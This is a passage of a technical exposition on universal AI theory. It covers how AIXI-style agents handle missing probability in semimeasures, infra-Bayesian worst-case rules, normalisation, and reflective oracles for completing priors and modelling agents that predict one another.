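The theorem doesn't make AIXI itself easier to approximate. To choose between two actions, an agent must compare their values, and lower bounds alone never establish that one value is smaller than the other. Leike and Hutter's limit computable agent, which stays within ε of the highest value, needs only a limit computable value function, so a lower semicomputable one doesn't improve their result. Conditioning on past percepts can also destroy lower semicomputability. Wyeth and Hutter see a possible use in the theory of AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs of limited length and running time. Lower semicomputability can help prove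 that AIXItl converges to AIXI, depending on the strength of AIXItl's proof system.

### Infra-Bayesianism and the case for the worst case

The definition of the core does not require an agent to use the lowest expectation. The most developed case for doing so comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel for agents whose environment is too complex to match any of their hypotheses. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy explains that each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. For example, the hypothesis that every second bit of a sequence is 0 corresponds to the set of all distributions under which this is true, whatever the values of the other bits. The agent has a prior over such sets. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected utility in each set and averages these values,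 weighted by the prior. It then chooses the policy with the highest average.

Kosoy's main argument is that the worst case provides a guarantee. If the true environment is in the set, the agent can expect at least the lowest value over the set. In Filan's second interview with Kosoy, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she considers averaging over the set instead. The average is a single distribution, so the agent is an ordinary Bayesian again, with guarantees only for environments that match its prior. If it assumes that the unknown bits are fair coin flips and they aren't, she says, it may fail to learn even the bits that follow a simple rule.

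Bayesian mixtures in general risk this failure, but by the selected-bits theorem, normalised M avoids it in her example. An agent therefore needs a guarantee more than a forecaster does, because the agent's rewards may depend on the unpredictable part, while the forecaster only has to get the predictable bits right.

Kosoy and Pathak make the guarantee precise for a simple learning problem. In each round, a learner picks an option, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that option. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. For a special case with linear rewards and constraints, they describe an efficient learner and compare it with the highest expected reward per round that it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Over T rounds, its total expected reward falls short of T times that value by at most √T,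 up to constant and logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The true hypothesis must be in the learner's class, but it need only describe the environment partially.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small infra-Bayesian agent for decision problems in which the state does not change. In an environment where the uncertainty had no known probabilities, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. This shows that the approach can be implemented, but it is weak evidence for pessimism, because the comparison used the criterion the infra-Bayesian agent was designed to optimise.

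A Choquet version of AIXI has the same form as an infra-Bayesian agent. The Choquet integral under the universal mixture ξ is the weighted average of the integrals under its components, because each of these integrals is an ordinary expectation under the corresponding P. We can therefore treat each component as a credal set and its weight as the prior probability of that set. If a program predicts correctly until it stops, the true measure is in its core, so the agent can expect at least the lowest value over that core.

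The sets that semimeasures can represent are much more limited, however, because a program that has stopped makes no further predictions. For example, no semimeasure can leave the first bit completely open and still require the second to be 0. It would have to assign zero to both 0 and 1 as first bits, which would leave no probability for any longer string, so its core would contain every measure.

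### Beliefs after an observation

Kosoy says that if an agent updates every distribution in its credal set separately, it may abandon a plan that was best at the start. Infra-Bayesianism uses more general objects than credal sets to avoid this. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the agent keeps a record of the value the plan would have had in those branches.

Updating a semimeasure and updating its core can give different predictions. For example, let the first symbol be 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, with 0.2 missing, and let the second symbol after a 0 be a fair coin flip. If we observe a 0 and condition the semimeasure, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.25/0.5 = 1/2. But measures in the core can assign the missing 0.2 to sequences that begin with 00 or to sequences that begin with 01. Updating each measure separately therefore gives probabilities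 from 0.25/0.7 ≈ 0.36 to 0.45/0.7 ≈ 0.64 that the next symbol is 0.

Wyeth and Hutter's agent conditions the semimeasure, which removes the programs that have already stopped. They report that a policy which maximises the Choquet value at the start remains optimal at all later times with probability one. This is because the Choquet value is an ordinary expectation under P, and the utility of each finite history is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the agent's later plans. The agent therefore doesn't need the additional machinery of infra-Bayesianism to keep to its plans.

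### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism". Kosoy and Pathak note that natural axioms about preferences imply the worst-case rule. But one of the usual axioms is uncertainty aversion, which says that an agent indifferent between two bets must like a coin flip between them at least as much as either bet, because the flip can hedge against unknown probabilities. Someone who sees no reason to be averse to ignorance will reject this axiom, so the derivation won't persuade them.

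*Knightian uncertainty* rejects the worst-case rule and argues that it doesn't even protect an agent from bad outcomes. The essay's example has two boxes, each with a drawer A and a drawer B. The player doesn't know which box is on the table and has no probability for either.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (expected gain $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (expected gain $5) | gain $10 |

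The lowest expected gain is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so a player who follows the rule picks drawer A and loses $1,000 with a probability of 99%, although drawer B never leads to a loss. The rule takes the worst case over which box is on the table but averages over the known odds. A Choquet agent likewise assumes the worst only about the missing probability, so it will still take an action that is very likely to bring a low reward if a rare high reward makes up for it.

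Kosoy accepts a version of this description but regards it as a strength. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses and can learn which of them hold, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. For example, one hypothesis might put a low upper bound on the chance of a disaster in the next few seconds, and an agent that learned this could plan accordingly. This answers the complaint that such an agent would be too pessimistic to act, but it doesn't explain why an agent should assume the worst, rather than something average, about what it cannot learn.

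One possible explanation is that an agent cannot optimise what it is ignorant about. It can steer the futures it understands towards high utility, but not the rest. Unless someone else is steering those in its favour, they will probably be worse. This justifies some pessimism, but not assuming the worst case. In the perilous environment with possible rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose that an uncontrolled future gives an average reward of 1 per step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, and the agent should prefer it to the safe action. An uncontrolled future can also be better than a controlled one, for example if another agent is looking after this one.

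A designer may also want pessimism as a safety measure, whatever the evidence supports. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a Bayesian agent that maximises the worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, because we can't list in advance all the failures we want it to avoid. The designer chooses how pessimistic the agent is by setting a parameter that determines the size of the set, whereas the size of a semimeasure's core depends on which programs happen to stop.

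### What short programs already contribute

Wyeth observes that the universal mixture already gives some weight to the worst case, before we decide what to do with the missing probability. If a history has a short description, a short program can behave normally until that history occurs and then produce the worst possible percepts forever. The worst percepts must be computable and must not depend on the agent's actions, as when the worst case is the lowest reward at every step. But a program of about the same length produces the best percepts forever, so the mixture also gives weight to the best case.

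We can bound the weight of these programs from below by adapting the argument that bounds the conditional loss. We build each program by joining three parts: an instruction to copy another program for n steps and then give the lowest reward forever, the shortest program for n, and any program that fits the history so far. After n steps, these programs together have at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)) of the mixture's remaining weight. The lower bounds for the conditional loss and for programs that switch to the highest reward have the same form.

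Where the loss is about this size, assigning it to the worst continuation increases that continuation's weight by at most a constant factor, which depends on the universal machine. The loss can be far larger at other lengths, such as a length equal to the number of halting programs of at most k bits, and the choice between pessimism and optimism can then matter much more. Wyeth's observation makes extreme continuations a natural part of the agent's beliefs, but it supports the best case as much as the worst.

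### Best cases, mixed rules and normalisation

An optimistic agent would use the highest expectation over the core. A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz lies in between and takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expectations. For an agent that always takes action 2 in the perilous environment, the rules give these values, compared with 1 for the safe policy:

| Rule | Possible rewards 1 and 2 | Possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 |
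|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Equal weights on worst and best | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Best case | 2 | 2 |
| Solomonoff normalisation | 2 | 2 |

With possible rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a Hurwicz agent prefers the safe policy only if it gives the worst case a weight above 3/4. Both the best case and the worst case depend on the list of rewards. Adding a reward of 10 raises the best-case value of always taking action 2 to 2/3 + 20/3, or about 7.3. An optimistic agent would then favor actions for which its hypotheses leave probability unassigned.

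Kosoy has shown that the worst-case rule, applied to a smaller credal set, also recommends any action that a mixed rule recommends, so the mixed rules are less of an alternative to the worst case than they seem. Let t be the weight on the worst case, and let a be an action that the mixed rule ranks highest. We take the measure in the credal set that is most favourable to a and mix every measure in the set with it, giving the original measure weight t and the favourable one weight 1 − t. Under the new set, the worst-case value of a equals its old mixed value. The worst-case value of any other action is at most its old mixed value, because the measure chosen for a can't be better for that action than its own best case. The worst-case rule therefore also ranks a highest.

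The disagreement about how pessimistic to be thus becomes a disagreement about which credal set to use. But the new set depends on the agent's utility function and available actions, so it no longer represents belief alone. Kosoy notes that if the utility function is complicated, the new prior over sets also has a less natural bias towards simplicity.

One can also accept that the missing probability represents ignorance and still want a single measure, such as normalised M. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that searching for a philosophically justified normalisation might be better than pessimism. For prediction, the selected-bits theorem supports normalisation.

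Normalisation is riskier for an agent. It gives action 2 in the perilous environment the same value as the best case, because it treats the rewards as continuing just as they do when percepts arrive. Under the universal mixture, some program always continues to predict, so there is always some probability to rescale. But if most of the agent's hypotheses stop predicting after a certain action, the normalised value of that action depends only on the few that remain, however little weight they had before.

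## Completing the prior with a reflective oracle

Solomonoff normalisation distributes the missing probability after we mix the hypotheses. We can instead turn each hypothesis into a probability measure first and then mix them. No algorithm can do this for all hypotheses, but programs can do it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs are likely to print, including programs that consult the oracle. The mixture is then a probability measure that dominates every hypothesis in its class and belongs to the class itself. But there are many reflective oracles, and they distribute the missing probability differently.

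### Why a halting oracle isn't enough

A halting oracle would let us compute M's predictions, but it would also allow new hypotheses that M doesn't dominate. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a program with a halting oracle can't in general predict another program that uses the same oracle.

The same problem arises for any oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose such an oracle answers whether a given program prints a 1 with probability above 1/2. A program can refer to its own code, so it can query the oracle about itself, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Either answer is wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

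### What a reflective oracle answers

A program T receives the symbols so far, x, and either prints one more or runs forever. It can flip coins and call the oracle. We write T(1|x) and T(0|x) for the probabilities that it prints a 1 or a 0. These add up to less than one if T has a positive probability of running forever.

A question to the oracle consists of a program T, a string x and a fraction p, and asks whether the probability of a 1 is above p. The oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a cutoff q with

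T(1|x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − T(0|x)

such that the oracle always answers yes when p is below q and no when p is above q. When p equals q, it may answer at random, with any probability of a yes. Each call is independent of the others.

For example, suppose T prints a 1 with probability 0.5, prints a 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.7. The cutoff can lie anywhere between these values, because the missing 0.2 could go to either symbol.

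The main definition in the 2015 paper covers only programs that print a 0 or a 1 with probability one, and for these programs q is T(1|x). In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues credit Fallenstein and colleagues with the version that also covers programs that can run forever, and extend that version to larger alphabets.

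It isn't obvious that such an oracle exists, because changing its answers changes what the programs print, which in turn changes the correct answers. Both papers use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some choice of answers is consistent with the behaviour it produces.

### From answers to a probability measure

We can find the cutoff by binary search. Suppose q is 0.6 in the example. The oracle answers yes for p = 1/2, no for 3/4, no for 5/8 and yes for 9/16, so q lies between 0.5625 and 0.625. Each further question halves this interval. If p equals q in one of the questions, the oracle may answer randomly, but q is then an endpoint of the remaining interval, so the search still converges to it.

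The completion of T assigns probability q to a 1 and 1 − q to a 0. With q = 0.6, half of the missing 0.2 goes to each symbol. By the definition of q, neither symbol gets less than T gave it. If we do this after every string and multiply the probabilities along each sequence, we get a probability measure at least as large as T's semimeasure on every string. The completion therefore lies in the core, the set of probability measures that satisfy the semimeasure's lower bounds.

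Some measures in the core aren't completions. Suppose that T behaves as above for the first symbol and flips a fair coin for the second. Across the core, the probability of a second 0 after a first 0 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on how the measure assigns the 0.2 missing from the first step. In a completion it is always 1/2, because no probability is missing at the second step.

The search queries the oracle about T but never runs T, so a program that loops forever can't delay the search. Every program has a completion, so we no longer need to know which programs halt.

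### The program that opposes its own prediction

Now let S be the program that queries the oracle on whether S's own probability of printing a 1 is above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the oracle answers yes and a 1 if it answers no. If S's cutoff q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and S would always print a 0, so q would have to be 0. If q were below 1/2, S would always print a 1, so q would have to be 1. So q must be 1/2, which means that S prints a 1 half the time and the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues note that this holds for every reflective oracle. If S used 0.9 instead of 1/2 in its query, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.1, by the same reasoning.

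The diagonal proof uses a program D of this kind, which prints whichever bit the prior makes less likely. Suppose the prior is a mixture that includes D, and that after some data D has weight 0.2 and the other hypotheses together give probability 0.55 to the next bit being 1.

- If the mixture gave a 1 more than 1/2, D would print a 0, and the mixture's probability of a 1 would be 0.8 · 0.55 = 0.44.
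- If the mixture gave a 1 less than 1/2, D would print a 1, and the probability would be 0.44 + 0.2 = 0.64.

Both cases are contradictory, so the mixture must assign probability exactly 0.5 to a 1. This happens if D prints a 1 with probability 0.3, since 0.44 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.5. The two bits are then equally likely under the mixture, and D's output is random.

D can still predict better than the mixture at some steps. If the other hypotheses assign probability 0.9 to a 1, the mixture's probability of a 1 is above 1/2 whatever D does, so D prints a 0 with certainty. At each such step, the mixture's log loss exceeds D's by at least one bit. But if D starts with weight w and generates the data, dominance limits the expected number of these steps to log₂(1/w), whereas the original proof needed them to continue forever.

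### A mixture inside its own class

An algorithm can list all programs that call the oracle, just as it can list all monotone machines. Completing each program and mixing the completions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a probability measure that dominates every completion. To approximate this mixture, we find the probabilities under the first n completions by binary search and ignore the rest, whose weights sum to 2^(−n). A program that calls the oracle can therefore sample from the mixture one symbol at a time. This program always prints a symbol, so completing it changes nothing, and the mixture is one of the hypotheses.

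This class contains every computable probability measure, whichever reflective oracle we use. The mixture is therefore additive and dominates all computable measures. This doesn't contradict the original diagonal proof, because no ordinary algorithm can approximate the mixture from below.

Weighting the hypotheses by simplicity causes probability to go missing again. Kusum gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of its shortest description. These weights add up to less than one, and we can't simply divide by their total because we can approximate it only from below.

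Wyeth and colleagues handle such weights with a program Q that refers to its own completion. After data x, Q prints the symbol a with probability

Σ w(ν) · ν(xa) / Q̄(x), summing over all hypotheses ν

where w(ν) is the weight of ν and Q̄ is the completion of Q, whose value at x the program finds by asking the oracle about itself. These probabilities may add up to less than one, in which case the oracle assigns the rest. Since completion never lowers a probability, Q̄(xa) is at least the weighted sum of the ν(xa). Q̄ therefore dominates every hypothesis, although it need not keep the ratios between the symbols' probabilities as Solomonoff normalisation does.

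### Rules that cover only part of the data

Kusum uses this closure property to study rules that predict only some of the data. Suppose a sequence alternates between a bit for whether the air pressure is low and a bit for whether it then rains. A rule might put the probability of rain after low pressure between 0.6 and 0.8, but not restrict the probability of rain at other times or the probability of low pressure.

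In general, a rule gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a 1 after every string, and the bounds are 0 and 1 where it makes no claim. Kusum assumes that an algorithm can compute both bounds. The true source must respect them but need not be computable. If d is the distance from the reflective predictor's probability of a 1 to the permitted interval, then

E[ Σ d² ] ≤ ½ (K + C) ln 2

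where the sum runs over all steps, K is the length of the shortest description of the bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The predictions therefore approach the permitted intervals with probability one. For a rule with a 100-bit description, ignoring the constant, the expected number of predictions more than 0.1 outside the interval is at most 3,466.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself. If the predictor gives rain a probability of 0.5 when the rule requires at least 0.6, the corrected version gives 0.6. If the predictor already satisfies the rule, or the rule sets no bound, the corrected version copies the predictor. A program can make these corrections with the oracle, so the corrected version belongs to the class and the predictor dominates it. This limits how much better the corrected version can do on any data. Under any source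 that satisfies the rule, every correction reduces the expected log loss, and larger corrections reduce it more. Because the total improvement is limited, the corrections must become small.

The argument doesn't carry over to M. M's predictions are only limit computable, so a hypothesis that copies most of them and corrects the others may fall outside the class that M dominates.

We get the selected-bits result as a special case. Where a computable rule predicts the next bit, we set both bounds to the predicted bit. Elsewhere we set them to 0 and 1. If the rule is always right on some sequence, the measure that gives this sequence probability 1 satisfies the bounds, however irregular the other bits are. The theorem holds with probability 1 under this measure, so it holds for the sequence itself. The predictor's probability for the correct selected bit therefore converges to 1. The comparison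 also limits the total log loss on these bits to (K + C) ln 2, so the sum of the errors is finite.

The same theorem covers rules that involve chance, provided they still indicate when they make no prediction. For example, each even bit might repeat the one before it with probability 3/4, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. With probability one, the reflective predictor learns the 3/4. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* left open whether normalised M does too, and Kusum's result doesn't settle this.

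A similar comparison shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. For example, suppose it infinitely often gives the next bit a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 of being 1, and enough of these probabilities are not close to 0.6 or 0.7. Then the proportion of those bits that are 1 approaches that range. The precise result uses a weighted proportion, in which predictions near 0.6 or 0.7 count less.

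### Agents that predict one another

Fallenstein and colleagues designed reflective oracles for game theory, where a similar circularity arises. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If each player could predict the other's choice with certainty, no pair of choices would be consistent, since the losing player would always switch.

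A player can use the oracle to pick an action with the highest expected utility. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, it asks about a program that prints a 1 with probability

½ (expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0 + 1)

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. If the actions are equally good, the oracle can answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers make each player choose heads half the time.

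These players know each other's programs, whereas Wyeth and colleagues study players who have to learn how the others behave. They start from a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play close to an approximate equilibrium if their beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. To meet this condition, each player's class of hypotheses must include the best responses of players who reason about the same class. Only small classes with this property were known before reflective oracles.

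The strategies that programs can compute with a fixed reflective oracle form such a class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applies if every player knows the payoffs, sees the others' actions, and uses the mixture over this class as its prior for the others' strategies. Wyeth and colleagues also treat a single long game whose rules the players don't know. The players in this game use Thompson sampling, which means that each one draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally in that environment for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to one. This result requires prior weights that sum to one, because otherwise the draw could fail to produce an environment.

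Both the reflective oracle and the completed prior can be limit computable. An algorithm can find such an oracle by assigning answers to a growing list of questions, running the programs for longer and longer, and backtracking whenever the answers conflict with what the programs print. It makes only finitely many substantial revisions to each answer, so its estimates converge, but we never know when the last such revision has happened.

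A limit computable oracle also removes an obstacle to choosing exactly the best action. An approximation of AIXI could switch forever between tied actions. The oracle resolves ties by randomising, and an optimal agent's action probabilities are limit computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions.

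### What the choice of oracle decides

No reflective oracle is computable. If an ordinary program could simulate one, the mixture would be a computable measure that dominates every computable measure, which the diagonal proof rules out. Only some reflective oracles are limit computable.

A program that immediately enters an infinite loop and never prints anything has a missing probability of 1 at every step, so its completion can be any measure. Depending on the reflective oracle, the completion can produce fair coin flips, a sequence of 1s, or the digits of Chaitin's number, which no algorithm can compute. Such a program is very short, so simplicity weights give its completion a large weight in the mixture. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every measure is computable with some reflective oracle, though no single oracle makes every measure computable.

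The oracle can also determine what a program does when no probability is missing. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is likely to print a 1, then prints a 1 if the answer is yes and a 0 if it is no. The oracle is right whether it always answers yes or always answers no. In games, the oracle can determine which equilibrium is played. If two drivers must both keep left or both keep right, some reflective oracles make them keep left and others make them keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it.

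The choice of oracle has little effect on prediction if the data come from a computable measure, because the mixture dominates that measure under every reflective oracle and its predictions converge to the true probabilities. An agent's values can depend on the oracle for much longer, because the agent may never try the actions on which the completions differ.

In the perilous environment, action 2 gives a reward of 2 or ends the percepts, with probability 1/2 each. Suppose the oracle's completion gives the reward of 2 a total probability of q after action 2, where q is at least 1/2, and otherwise gives the lowest possible reward at every later step. If that reward is 1, the value V of always taking action 2 satisfies

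V = q(1 + V/2) + (1 − q)

because each reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. So V is 2/(2 − q). If a reward of 0 is also possible, the last term disappears and V is 2q/(2 − q).

| Probability of a reward of 2 (q) | Value with possible rewards 1 and 2 | Value with possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The safe policy of always taking action 1 has value 1. If the possible rewards are 1 and 2, every completion lies in the core, so always taking action 2 has a value between 4/3 and 2 and is better under any oracle. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the better policy depends on the oracle. Always taking action 2 is better if q is above 2/3, and the safe policy is better if q is below 2/3.

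The range can also depend on how we write the program. The calculation assumes a program that prints nothing more once a reward other than 2 has followed action 2. Another program could keep flipping its coin after such a reward. The two programs have the same semimeasure because neither ever prints such a reward. But a completion can produce one, and after that the second program assigns probability at least 1/2 to a reward of 2 each time action 2 is used. If the possible rewards are 1 and 2, the second program's completions are worth at least 3/2.

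Completion removes the formal difficulties that missing probability causes for an agent. Every environment is now a probability measure, so the iterative and recursive values agree, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. But no evidence about the world supports one value of q over another. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't supply one.

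Completing the prior therefore moves the interpretive problem to the choice of oracle. Someone who reads the missing probability as ignorance can treat the oracle as one more unknown and keep the whole range of values. Someone who reads it as a chance of death can't accept a completion as it stands, because the completion gives zero probability to a history ending. Even with a special percept for death, the oracle would still determine how much of the missing probability that percept receives.

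Agents that learn about one another are also assumed to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. An agent that predicts only its own behaviour and a computable environment doesn't need the assumption, because its environment doesn't use an oracle.
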